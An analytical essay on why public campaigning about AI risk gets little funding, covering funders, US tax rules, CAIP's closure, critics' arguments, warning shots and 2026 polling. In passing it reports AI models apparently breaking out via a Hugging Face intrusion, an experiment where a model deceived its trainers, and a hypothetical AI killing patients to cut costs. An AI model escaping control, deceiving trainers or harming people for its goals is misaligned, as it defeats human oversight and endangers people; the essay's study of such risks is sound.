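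None of this explains why a particular campaign group did or didn't get a grant. Donors in AI safety mostly reason in private, as one regular reviewer of the field's charities has complained. The best account of their concerns is second-hand, from a former employee of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that closed in 2025. He discussed the group's failure with several people who knew the funders. He had first thought that funders were broadly against advocacy, but came to think that most would support it if the group met a very high standard, which very few could meet.

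He heard two main concerns. Some funders thought a mediocre group could use up the attention of legislators and their staff, leaving less for better advocates. Others thought advocacy was riskier than research, because a bad campaign can turn AI into a partisan issue or help pass a flawed law that nobody repeals, while a bad paper usually wastes only the money spent on it. He thought the second concern was stronger and justified holding advocacy to a higher standard than research, though not as high a standard as funders applied.

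Campaigners also suspect that funders worry about their reputation. The 2026 appeal to donors claims that such worries make Coefficient Giving cautious about political work, especially work that opposes particular companies, though this is the campaigner's inference. Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours reported in January 2025 that the funder had stopped supporting many Republican-leaning think tanks. His report slightly supports the inference, since politics apparently affects some of the funder's grants, but those think tanks were not grassroots campaigns.

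A more hostile theory is that people around Coefficient Giving are too close to the AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, who funds its grants, has invested in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who used to help run Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president. The forum commenter who raised this theory thinks both men are sincere but suspects a subtler bias, in which an organisation hires people who share its outlook and so rarely hears the case for pressuring companies. There is no direct evidence for this, and there is one counterexample.

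A stake in Anthropic evidently doesn't stop a donor from funding advocacy groups. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, led Anthropic's first big funding round and is also the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has been much more willing to pay for advocacy. The fund supported CAIP more than once, and it has also funded Encode, an advocacy group that began among young people, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. According to a commenter on CAIP's closure, it has funded PauseAI too.

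Part of the difference may come from how the Survival and Flourishing Fund makes decisions. Several evaluators judge applications separately, and the fund's method favours groups that at least one evaluator is excited about over groups that all of them find acceptable. This should help controversial applicants. A campaign that one evaluator considers vital and three consider harmful has a chance there, but would probably be rejected by a funder whose team had to agree.

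### American tax law

Most American charities are 501(c)(3) organisations, named after a section of the tax code. Donors can deduct gifts to them from their taxable income. In return, these organisations may do only limited lobbying and may not support or oppose candidates for office. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit and take some part in elections, as long as its primary purpose remains social welfare. Donors can't deduct gifts to it.

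Many 501(c)(3) organizations choose a test that ties their lobbying limit to their budget. One that spends $1 million a year on its mission may spend up to $175,000 of it on lobbying. No more than a quarter of that, or $43,750, may go toward urging the public to contact legislators about specific legislation, and this lower limit covers much grassroots campaigning. But the test measures only spending, so volunteers' unpaid hours don't count toward either limit. A film that explains AI risk without asking viewers to support a bill doesn't count as lobbying.

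The tax deduction makes gifts to (c)(3) bodies cheaper. Suppose that someone with an income of $5 million gives $1 million in cash to a (c)(3) organisation. Since 2026 donors can't deduct the part of their gifts that falls below 0.5% of their income, and top earners save at most 35 cents in federal tax for each dollar they deduct:

- The part that doesn't count is 0.5% of $5 million, or $25,000.
- The donor deducts the other $975,000 and saves 35% of it, or $341,250.
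- The gift therefore costs the donor $1,000,000 − $341,250 = $658,750.

State taxes can reduce the cost further. A gift of $658,750 to a (c)(4) organisation would cost the same donor just as much, so a dollar given to a (c)(4) has to do about 1.5 times as much good to be the better choice. Somebody who believed that campaigning was several times as effective at the margin would still give to the (c)(4). For smaller gifts, the (c)(4)'s disadvantage can disappear. A donor with an income of $3 million who gives $15,000 in total gets no deduction, because the total does not exceed the 0.5% floor.

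Institutions face bigger obstacles than individuals. Corporate matching schemes often can't give to (c)(4) bodies, and neither can most donor-advised funds, which hold money that people have already set aside for charity. Private foundations can, but only for non-partisan work and with a burdensome procedure for supervising each grant, so they have traditionally stuck to (c)(3) organisations. The former CAIP employee estimated that such rules put about 38% of American giving out of reach. In 2025 he also went through the grants that AI safety funders had made public:

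| Funder | Public record on 501(c)(4) organisations in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | One grant found, to Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Several, among them CAIP and Encode |
| Future of Life Institute | Has a (c)(4) of its own; one recent grant to another group, Encode |
| Founders Pledge | Doesn't fund their work |
| Long-Term Future Fund | None found |
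| Longview Philanthropy | None found, but it seems to keep most of its grants private |

Tax law restricts some groups, but it can't be the main reason there is so little public-facing work. In a 2024 forum discussion started by Roko, a member of MIRI's communications team wrote that its work in Washington was "limited by our status as a 501(c)(3)". But (c)(3) groups can legally publish books, make videos, run courses and protest outside company offices. When the 2026 appeal urged donors to switch to (c)(4) groups, a commenter replied that (c)(3) groups that did advocacy, such as PauseAI US, were short of money too. If tax law were the main obstacle, those groups should have been doing well.

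The appeal accepts that the distinction between research and advocacy matters more than tax status, but still describes the shortage as worst among (c)(4) groups. That seems plausible for lobbying, which the law restricts most, but it does little to explain PauseAI's budget, since most of its chapters are outside the United States.

### Results are hard to trace

A funder can read a research group's papers but usually can't sit in on an advocacy group's meetings. The advocacy group can report how many meetings it held, but much of its work has to stay private. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* complains jokingly that "there is no h-index for minds changed," referring to the citation-based measure that academics use to rank each other.

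Shared credit makes the problem worse. If ten groups press a minister for two years and she then acts, each can claim to have helped, but none can show that she wouldn't have acted without it. The head of CeSIA thinks policymakers are persuaded by hearing the same message repeated by seemingly independent sources. If so, credit is hardest to assign in the most effective campaigns.

He also says that funders treat repetition as waste. Senior people often told him that somebody already "covered" an institution, and he sometimes found that one person had given one talk there in 2023. A grantmaker who looks for new ideas will tend to reject the tenth group with the same message, even if that group would be the one to convince a minister. How often this happens is unclear, because his evidence comes from his own meetings and he is looking for money himself.

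Experiments can't easily settle the matter either. He cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, which he considers the most effective known method of persuasion, shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, a trial would need about 2,450 people who had the conversation and as many who didn't. His target audience is at most 1,000 policymakers, which is too few.

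The effects of public education are much easier to measure. Anyone with a modest budget can show an article or a video to a few hundred people and survey them before and after. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies how to communicate AI risk, did this with Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*. It is still hard to trace how viewers' opinions affect laws, but the same is true of governance papers. Difficulty of measurement therefore explains the shortage of lobbyists better than it explains the shortage of videos.

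Funders may also be right to hold unclear results against a group, since the results may be unclear because the group has no effect.

### Status and recruitment

The head of CeSIA also thinks people in AI safety admire research and barely notice the work that changes policy. He says the people who judge think tanks often have a researcher's instincts and enjoy new arguments. The former CAIP employee makes a similar claim about the large funders, which by his count employ four times as many academic researchers as experts in advocacy. He didn't publish the count. Even if it is right, the funders might employ more researchers only because they mostly assess research.

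It is clearer that the field recruited people with technical interests. For years, worries about advanced AI spread mainly through forums where people discuss mathematics, philosophy and computer science, and the programmes that train newcomers mostly prepare them for research. When MIRI announced its change of strategy, one reader, who was otherwise delighted, wondered whether staff hired for their technical knowledge could learn to do policy and outreach. The member of its communications team said that MIRI seemed quiet in 2024 in large part because it was busy making the change. An organisation that decides to address the public can therefore take a year or more to get started.

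A shortage of suitable people doesn't explain everything. A reader of the 2026 appeal reported having five or six years of experience in lobbying and advocacy, and good contacts in the relevant British government departments. This person said they had seen only one or two suitable jobs in AI safety in six to twelve months of looking. This is only one case, but someone like that should have found work easily if the main shortage were of willing advocates. However, some people told the former CAIP employee that the field lacked skilled advocates whom funders could trust. Jobs and trusted advocates may both be scarce, since funders won't pay to create jobs for candidates they don't trust.

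Research probably has more status than campaigning, and many people in the field would agree. The idea that this steered money away from campaigning is mostly campaigners' conjecture, since a funder who believed that research did more good would have made the same grants.

### Careful language for the sake of access

Some organisations that take catastrophic risk seriously avoid saying so in public. The strongest evidence comes from the head of the think tank CeSIA, who admits in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that CeSIA removed the page about risks from its website to look more institutional. He also regrets that a campaign for international "red lines" on AI, in which CeSIA took part, dropped the detailed explanation of the risks from its FAQ.

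He also describes a larger case, in which about ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed the call for red lines, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. It referred repeatedly to "unacceptable risks" without naming any, not even cyberattacks. The drafters hoped to start a discussion, and feared that officials who disagreed about one risk would ignore the whole submission. CeSIA spent two weeks pushing for more specific language, then declined to sign and sent in its own text. He considers the drafters thoughtful people who made a defensible bet. But he says that almost all the think tanks whose members speak freely to him about extinction are vague about it in public.

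Jason Green-Lowe, who ran CAIP, saw the same habit in Washington, where some groups present themselves as ordinary national security think tanks and others just want to avoid attacks from politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz. He thinks posing as an ordinary think tank fails because politicians who believe it have no special reason to call the group in an AI emergency, and those who see through it have a reason not to trust the group.

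But a group that speaks plainly can lose access to policymakers. The head of CeSIA says that international institutions give purely campaigning organisations only limited access, and that CeSIA gets some of its invitations because officials see it as serious. Dean Ball, an American policy writer who opposes early regulation, has said that people in global policy circles consider it impolite to talk about very powerful AI, partly because they see the idea as an American imperialist construct. A think tank that depends on these circles has good reason to choose its words carefully.

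Organisations that don't mention extinction aren't always censoring themselves. Few of the 1,534 United Nations submissions used words like "takeover", but when a reader had an AI model classify them all, it found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control or something similar. The head of CeSIA then went through 64 relevant submissions with the help of another model and found only about nine that mentioned extinction or the permanent loss of human control. He takes the low number as a sign that organisations hold back, but many may worry about losing control of AI systems without expecting humanity to die out. The joint submission is better evidence of self-censorship, because he knew what some of the people involved believed in private.

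Careful language helps to explain why organisations that already had staff and money did so little to tell the public about the most extreme risks, since a think tank that won't mention extinction on its website is unlikely to make a film about it. Such caution doesn't explain why donors preferred research.

### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP was an exception because it named catastrophic risk openly and asked Congress for laws strong enough to reduce it. Its main proposal was a licensing system for the most advanced AI, with independent auditors, rules on hardware security, legal liability for developers and emergency powers for the government. Each year it also promoted smaller measures with a better chance of passing, such as protection for whistleblowers. It mostly did insider policy work and lobbying, so its history is better evidence of how funders treat advocacy in general than of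 how they treat public education.

In two years CAIP's staff held 406 meetings with aides to members of Congress. They also ran eight briefings that reached more than 150 congressional staff, and an event at which AI safety teams demonstrated dangerous uses of AI to officials and legislators. According to the former employee, three congressional offices accepted CAIP's changes to draft bills. One change widened the powers of a safety office. CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the offices behind them quoted it in their press releases. The former employee says "we don't really know" whether any of this had an impact.

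The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported CAIP, but not with enough money to keep it open. A commenter on the former employee's account noted that neither Open Philanthropy nor any other big grantmaker had contributed. The former employee doesn't accuse the grantmakers of carelessness, and says he knows of no funder that turned CAIP down without at least a brief evaluation. The head of CeSIA thought CAIP's strategy was sound and its numbers were impressive, and says he doesn't know why it didn't get the money it needed.

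CAIP closed because it lacked funds. Several people who knew the funding world told the former employee that CAIP's own failings mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. It had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff also disagreed about how to pursue its mission, which contributed to the early departure of two members of the founding team. He came to give these problems more weight, although he still thinks that funders expected too much of advocacy groups and were biased towards research. His admission deserves some trust because it goes against his own interest, but it relies on what others told him, and the funders have not confirmed it.

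CAIP's history fits nearly every explanation. It was a (c)(4) organisation that lobbied, couldn't prove its impact, spoke bluntly and had trouble with its staff. Americans for Responsible Innovation was also a (c)(4) that lobbied Congress, and it too must have found its impact hard to prove, yet it received $3 million from Open Philanthropy. So neither tax status nor lobbying was enough to rule a group out. Americans for Responsible Innovation had a larger team with more experience of traditional policy work, and it dealt with present harms as well as catastrophic ones. Open Philanthropy may have preferred its staff or its milder message, but the public record doesn't show which.

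## Arguments against campaigning in public, and the replies

Unlike most funders, some critics have publicly explained why they think campaigning on AI risk is useless or harmful. Two of the most careful critics have ties to OpenAI, and many of the people who reply to them run campaigns, so almost everyone in the debate has a stake in it.

### Making AI policy partisan

When one party adopts a cause, the other may oppose it for that reason alone. Holden Karnofsky, formerly of Coefficient Giving, thinks AI is unusually prone to this. In remarks reproduced in *Quotes*, a collection of statements on how AI safety work can backfire, he says it is easy to annoy people about AI and polarise them against you, because whatever you want, some coalition wants the exact opposite. By contrast, he says, people who object to parts of global health work mostly just want to give it less priority.

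Karnofsky's argument covers more than campaigning. His examples include a safety researcher who does great work but irritates one important person. But a campaign that addresses millions of people has far more chances to irritate somebody, so the argument probably counts more against campaigning than against most other work.

The head of CeSIA answers in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that AI policy is already partisan. That reply is weak, because a partisan dispute can still get worse. A better reply is that opinions about AI risk don't closely follow party lines. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that AI "doomers" fit in better on the right than on the left. He thinks one group of critics on the left hates the industry too much to believe it is about to do anything important. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in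 *AI #179 Part 2* that the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran jointly introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in Congress in 2026, though this doesn't show how other members would vote.

Polls that put the same question to supporters of both parties every year would do much to settle whether campaigning makes AI risk a partisan issue. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 70% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans wanted stricter rules in 2023, and that the gap had grown to 20 points by 2026. The issue would clearly have become partisan, but campaigners might not be to blame, because voters also copy their party's leaders. If the gap widened mainly where campaigners were active, that would be much stronger evidence that they caused it.

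### Fixing the wrong approach in law

Ball opposes most proposals for governing AI, even though he puts the chance of something he would call superintelligence within 20 years at more than 80%. He also worries about terrorists misusing AI and about a future in which it leaves most people with little worthwhile work. But he told 80,000 Hours that people are still very far from understanding the shape of the problem, and that early rules constrain later ones and could lock in a bad arrangement. His example is open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. He thinks it might stop a few companies from gathering too much power. If so, legislators who restricted it now for fear of losing control of AI would remove a safeguard against that concentration of power.

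Simple demands are especially open to this criticism. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Ball called the 2025 statement against building superintelligence counterproductive and silly, and said that any practical version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". Da Rui and Fournes reply that a movement can't rally behind a hedged set of policies. They add that PauseAI would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one emerged. That may be sincere, but PauseAI has spent three years recruiting people around a pause and could lose many of them if it changed its demand.

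Their better reply is that waiting is also hard to undo, because the more public infrastructure depends on AI companies' products, the harder it is for a government to restrain those companies. So the disagreement is partly about which becomes hard to reverse sooner, a bad law or a country's dependence on unregulated AI. Studying how often legislatures have corrected their early laws on other technologies would help to answer that. Campaigners could also address part of Ball's objection by demanding rules that expire unless legislators renew them.

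Ball now has a personal interest in the answer, because he is joining OpenAI to build a team on frontier AI policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. In an extract that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, Ball argues that AI companies have just a few months to earn good margins on a new model before competitors catch up, so every week of delay hurts them. The companies do bear that cost, but it has little to do with whether the rules causing the delay are the wrong ones.

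### Awareness that feeds the race

Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and has since become a critic of much of the AI safety field, calls it "pessimization" when people pursuing a goal bring about its opposite. He thinks this happens easily when advocates raise the alarm without good proposals for what people should do. Some people who hear that AI could become enormously powerful, but don't hear of anything useful they can do about it, will decide to build it themselves. On his account, much of the early awareness of AI risk led people to found the companies that are now racing each other.

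Jaan Tallinn's career fits this account. He fears that the race to build human-level AI could soon lead to extinction, yet he was an early investor in DeepMind, whose founders openly set out to build such AI (Salon, 2024).

*"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure* replies that Ngo is giving a special name to several familiar ways of failing: some people ignored the warnings, some opportunists used talk of safety to raise money, and the early advocates misjudged how many listeners would hear only that AI was a very big deal. The essay also objects that Ngo compares real movements with an imaginary one that makes no mistakes, when he should compare them with whoever would otherwise have taken their place. For AI, it guesses, that would have been futurists who were optimistic about the technology and would hardly have noticed the danger. Ngo agreed in the comments that people could use the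 concept to demoralise anyone who tries something difficult, and said that failing to describe the mechanisms more precisely would count against his idea.

This part of the argument may never be settled, because nobody can rerun history without the early advocates. But Ngo's most detailed evidence, in *What just happened?*, is about how researchers who cared about safety helped AI companies advance, not about public campaigning. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, led OpenAI's push to build larger language models, partly on the grounds that safety research needed stronger ones. Several safety-minded researchers worked on WebGPT, which let a model browse the web and was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. One justification was that models able to look things up would be more honest.

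Ngo thinks those in the field let this happen partly because they were afraid to criticise powerful people in public. He includes himself. He once voted down a critical forum post, and thinks he did so because he feared that the field would alienate OpenAI. The people he describes mostly tried to influence companies from within, so this history is at least as much an argument against quiet influence as against campaigning.

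The objection is more serious for public education that ends without a request than for a group such as PauseAI, whose request clearly doesn't encourage anyone to start an AI company. It also conflicts with the view of most people BlueDot Impact interviewed, who thought more public concern would help even without a specific policy to support. New laboratories are probably a smaller worry than in 2015, since the existing ones already have enormous resources. The greater danger now may be that a politician learns AI will be powerful and concludes that her country must build it first. Film-makers could cheaply test whether their films have this effect by asking viewers, before and after a screening, whether their country should slow down or race ahead.

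### Losing access to officials

Groups that campaign may lose their invitations from officials and damage the standing of others who work on the same problem, as some of BlueDot Impact's interviewees feared in Britain. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that public advocacy for strong rules could be valuable, but that calls for a pause risked pushing events towards the worse of two scenarios he had described. A reader, recalling that working at Google had made them much fonder of advertising for a while, asked Ngo to state his employer more prominently, and he did.

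Campaigners reply that experts can keep their good relations with officials while other groups apply pressure from outside. In farm animal welfare, for example, a food company may prefer a deal with a moderate group because a more radical one could otherwise break into its suppliers' sheds and film the animals. Da Rui and Fournes add that a politician who privately agrees with an expert can still back down when industry lobbyists press her, unless a visible movement holds her to that view.

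This works only if officials can tell the groups apart. PauseAI tries to make that easier by keeping its protests mainstream in tone and refusing to ally with groups it expects to encourage violence. Its conference at the European Parliament and its German chapter's briefings suggest that a campaigning group can keep some access, at least to elected politicians. Diplomats and civil servants may be less forgiving, because they don't need votes.

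Staying quiet also carries a risk, since officials may never learn what the experts most fear. When Yoshua Bengio announced an update to the International AI Safety Report in October 2025, Connor Leahy, a well-known campaigner on AI risk, praised the effort but called it disheartening that the update didn't discuss superintelligence, extinction or loss of control. The head of CeSIA suggests that cautious organisations invite blunter people to speak at their events. AI Safety Connect, which runs large side events at the international AI summits, once had the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argue to its guests that doom is 99.999% certain. Some policymakers left shaken, by his account.

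Campaigners may also have less access to lose than the objection implies. Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held about AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, including ten with Google, and 12 were with civil society groups. Researchers could use such records to check whether organisations got fewer meetings after they began campaigning, compared with similar organisations that did not campaign.

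### Waiting for events to persuade people

Many people who worry about AI expect a "warning shot", an alarming event short of catastrophe, to do most of the persuading. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* explains why with a personal story, in which the writer knew his diet was unhealthy but changed it only after a routine blood test gave a bad result. Political scientists describe a similar pattern, "punctuated equilibrium", in which policy barely moves for years and then changes a lot after a shock. If AI policy works that way, years of campaigning might achieve less than a single warning shot.

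Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, objects that people have to understand an event before it can warn them. She sets three conditions for an effective warning shot:

- It gives people information that they already know would confirm that AI is dangerous and needs urgent action.
- They can recognise this quickly.
- It points to an appropriate next step.

She imagines an AI that controls intensive care machines and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this will reduce costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another blames a faulty update. A victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have lost interest, and some of those still following the story want to debate end-of-life care instead.

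Elmore gives ChatGPT as an example of a warning shot that worked. She already knew the arguments about whether a machine could master human language and what it would mean if one did, so ChatGPT led her to quit her job in another field and found PauseAI US a few months later. But the example helps her opponents a little, since she also says that almost everyone was surprised to see a computer talk like that. Most of those people had learnt what computers couldn't do from ordinary life, without any help from campaigners, but they didn't know what to do next.

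Experts can miss a warning too. Elmore says AI safety researchers used to agree that a model deceiving its trainers would be a reason to stop. When an Anthropic experiment produced something of the kind, they argued about whether it counted, and the researchers who ran it criticised journalists for misleading coverage. In a remark quoted under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, the writer Gwern similarly says that a warning shot is a conclusion, not an observation, and that somebody else can always call the same event a minor bug that is easy to fix.

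Some of Elmore's readers thought she was attacking a weak version of the idea. One said that campaigners who expect sudden opportunities should keep policy proposals ready, protect their credibility and build relationships before they need them. Elmore agreed, but said that nobody can exploit a sudden opportunity without groundwork. The remaining disagreement is about what the groundwork should be. Think tanks can prepare proposals without any public campaign, but Elmore thinks large numbers of ordinary people need to understand the danger in advance.

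An older view holds that preparing for warning shots is pointless because a dangerous AI would give no warning before it was too late. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that this view is less convincing now. Companies retrain and replace their models so often that a model with dangerous aims might make a clumsy early attempt to achieve them, before its developers could change them.

### What happened after the incidents of 2026

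The break-in at Hugging Face was a good test of both sides' arguments. OpenAI itself announced on 21 July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had done it (Klonick 2026, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*). People therefore didn't face the confusion in Elmore's hospital story, and the event met her second condition fairly well.

But people disagreed about what the incident meant. Kate Klonick, a legal scholar, argues that the real lesson isn't that AI went rogue, and that self-serving hype about the incident is steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. Lieu thought a model had gone rogue, and cited the incident as a reason for the AI Kill Switch Act. He also cited Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which he said had insufficient guardrails. Because Klonick and Lieu drew such different conclusions from the incident, it met Elmore's first and third conditions only in part.

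A bipartisan bill is a respectable result for a single event, and Mowshowitz describes it as short and fairly straightforward. But introducing a bill is easy, and few bills become law. In his announcement, Lieu mentions the incident and the models but not voters or campaign groups. That is weak evidence that organised groups played little part, since politicians don't always say who persuaded them.

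Congress had also begun to pay attention before the Hugging Face break-in. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, 40 sitting members had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by early July, up from a handful in early 2023. The essay gives a doubling time of about five and a half months, which doesn't fit these figures. If the handful was five members, the number doubled three times in three and a half years, or about once every 14 months. At either rate, the rise began too early for the break-in to explain it.

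Governments don't always focus on the risks that campaigners care most about. Charbel Raphael, the head of CeSIA, thinks the release of Fable 5 created a brief opportunity, but says policymakers still worried about the wrong things. At the most recent G7 meeting, the main AI risk on the agenda was child safety, and the ministers' declaration covered cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction but not loss of control. This fits Elmore's view that people interpret an alarming event in terms they already know. Separately, Raphael cited a more encouraging sign: 22 countries signed a call to keep AI under human control, which Finland helped to start.

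In September AI companies paused some of their own work, and the White House announced a voluntary accord with leading companies. Someone who thinks people will be persuaded by events could say that one summer achieved more than three years of marches. Campaigners could reply that companies can end a voluntary pause whenever they like, and that governments settled for promises because too few voters demanded a law. Both accounts fit the facts. None of the year's events met the stricter standard in *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, which counts a warning shot as convincing only if more than half of policymakers then want to stop AI development. The 40 members of Congress who had even discussed the subject made up about 7% of the total.

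Campaigners did help keep the incident in the news. Press coverage of PauseAI's march through London in November described the break-in, four months after it happened.

Somebody could study whether organised groups shaped the political response. It would suggest the groundwork mattered if members of Congress whose offices PauseAI US's volunteers had visited before July were more likely to support the new bills than similar members they hadn't visited. The comparison would have to allow for members' earlier opinions, because volunteers may find it easier to meet politicians who already agree with them.

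Other events could not persuade anyone at first because few people knew about them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses two that became public late, an incident at RubyGems in May 2026 and a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. It warns that the European Union's duty to report such incidents has important gaps. Anyone who expects events to persuade people should therefore want stronger reporting rules, but getting those rules also takes campaigning.

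### Whether the work is scarce because it does little good

The critics' best arguments that campaigning does little good are that public opinion has little influence on a decision like this one, that nobody can build a large movement in time, and that governments won't agree to a pause anyway. Da Rui and Fournes list all three among the strongest objections to their own work. They reply that organised voters change what politicians can risk doing, that PauseAI has already built a good deal on very little money, and that people don't try to stop the race partly because they believe nobody can.

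The last reply is only partly convincing. Believing that a pause is impossible can help make it so, but a pause might also be impossible for reasons unrelated to people's beliefs, such as a government cheating in secret. Charbel Raphael cites a study by Krueger and colleagues that found that enforcing a pause through computer hardware is feasible. This helps with the technical problem, but governments would still have to want a pause. Da Rui and Fournes also argue that an organised public would be useful for any serious safety policy, even if a pause never happened. This is plausible only if the campaign's supporters would accept something less than a pause.

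The scarcity of public campaigning would be stronger evidence against it if donors had funded it on a reasonable scale and seen it fail. Mostly they haven't, because the norm against outreach took hold before there was much evidence either way. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. If so, the experts' own work will achieve little until more people campaign. A funder could learn more about whether campaigning works by paying for it in some places but not others and comparing what politicians do in each.

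### Doubts about the risk itself

Other critics object to mass campaigning because they don't think catastrophe is likely. Ball thinks the chance of an AI turning on humanity of its own accord is low, though not zero. He expects an AI seeking power to do so by creating economic value, as successful companies do, because violence is expensive. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* calls the proposed ban a futile and potentially dangerous attempt to halt technological progress.

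*The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* criticises the movement's politics. It compares some of the doomers' possible allies with the moralists who once opposed novels and comic books, although it grants the doomers themselves more intellectual authority. One reader complained in the comments that the essay treats many different people as a single movement and assumes human-level AI isn't near, which naturally makes the campaigners' behaviour seem silly.

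A more substantial worry concerns priorities. AlgorithmWatch, which studies how algorithms affect society, says that the possibility of extinction dwarfs every other problem for people who believe in it, and that this shows in how resources are allocated. If those people are wrong, a successful mass campaign would spread their distorted priorities to the public and draw attention away from harms AI is already causing.

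Well-informed people disagree widely about the risk. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours says in *Quotes* that some put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 0.1% and others at 50%, and that discussion hasn't brought their estimates closer. He adds that many ways of preventing loss of control concentrate power in fewer hands, which is dangerous in itself.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. A researcher at Redwood Research tentatively estimated that a serious international effort could cut the risk of an AI takeover from about 45% to about 7%, a fall of 38 percentage points, or 84%. He has since lowered his estimate of the reduction. Suppose that the same effort would also create a 1% risk of permanent tyranny, an invented figure, and that tyranny would be as bad as a takeover. For somebody who starts from a 45% risk of takeover, the effort lowers the combined risk by 37 points.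 For somebody who starts from 0.1%, the same 84% cut removes only 0.084 points, so the effort raises the combined risk by about 0.9 points.

The same data could settle for both of these people whether campaigning makes AI partisan, makes groups lose access or prepares the public for a warning shot. They would still disagree about whether to campaign for such an effort, and proof that campaigning worked would please the first person but alarm the second.

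## What the public believes and which messages change it

Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, the American magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters about AI. Of these, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. Jain reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that a quarter of the voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI as a top issue.

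Pollsters distinguish between concern, which is the worry people express when asked about a subject, and salience, which is how high they rank it among everything else they care about. A campaign needs salience, not just concern, to make politicians fear losing votes.

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters think extinction is likely, and 25% think so but don't put AI in their top two issues. That leaves only about 2% who both think extinction is likely and put AI in their top two. They are roughly a third of the 6% who put AI in their top two, so most of the voters who care most about AI probably have other reasons, such as jobs. These shares are rough because, with rounding, the 2% could be anything from 1% to 3%.

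### How pollsters measure salience

The result depends heavily on the question. Gallup (2026) asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and lets them answer in their own words. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* tables have no separate line for AI. The nearest category, the advancement of computers and technology, stayed at 1% or less from April to September 2026. Someone who answers "jobs" because of AI may be counted under unemployment, so the true figure could be a little higher.

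At the other extreme, the British firm Public First (unconnected with the American campaign group Public First Action) polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media (2026) reports that just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security.

| Question | Sample and date | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
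| Most important problem facing the country, in people's own words | US adults, April to September 2026 | 1% or less for computers and technology | Gallup |
| Two top issues | 3,008 US registered voters, May to June 2026 | 6% for AI | Jain |
| Top concerns for the next five years | Over 18,000 people in 15 countries, published June 2026 | Just over a third for AI | GZERO Media |

A campaigner could truthfully quote any of these figures, but the first two are better guides to how people will vote, because respondents could choose only one or two issues. The third shows that people expect AI to matter more in future. It is also the only one to cover countries outside the West, including India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil and Vietnam. However, an average over 15 countries can hide large differences between them.

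In the American midterm elections of November 2026, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That left about three in ten for all other issues combined. The same two issues led the exit poll published by CBS News (2026).

In Britain, too, most people were concerned about AI and supported regulating it, but far fewer considered it a priority, according to YouGov polling that BlueDot Impact cited in 2025. The research group Diffusion.Au surveyed 2,911 adults there in December 2025, and its *UK Compass* describes the public as overwhelmingly worried about AI and keen to have it controlled.

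Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, thinks that AI stays a theoretical danger for voters until it affects their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. He compares it with abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 once it happened. His own poll offers a hint of the same pattern, because voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. He also says anybody who claims to know the political implications is lying.

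### Trends since 2023

The longest series comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* gives these results, in percentages of US adults:

| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
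|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

In its latest survey, Pew Research Center (2026) polled 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. Pew's title is accurate for the whole period, but nearly all of the rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT was spreading at the time and the open letters of 2023 were drawing attention to AI risk, so the surveys can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from the effect of the letters.

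Concern has been flat since then, through three years of books, marches and media appearances, which is mildly discouraging for people who do public education. But the question is about daily life and doesn't measure how strong the concern is, so someone who moved from mild concern in 2023 to real fear in 2026 would give the same answer both times.

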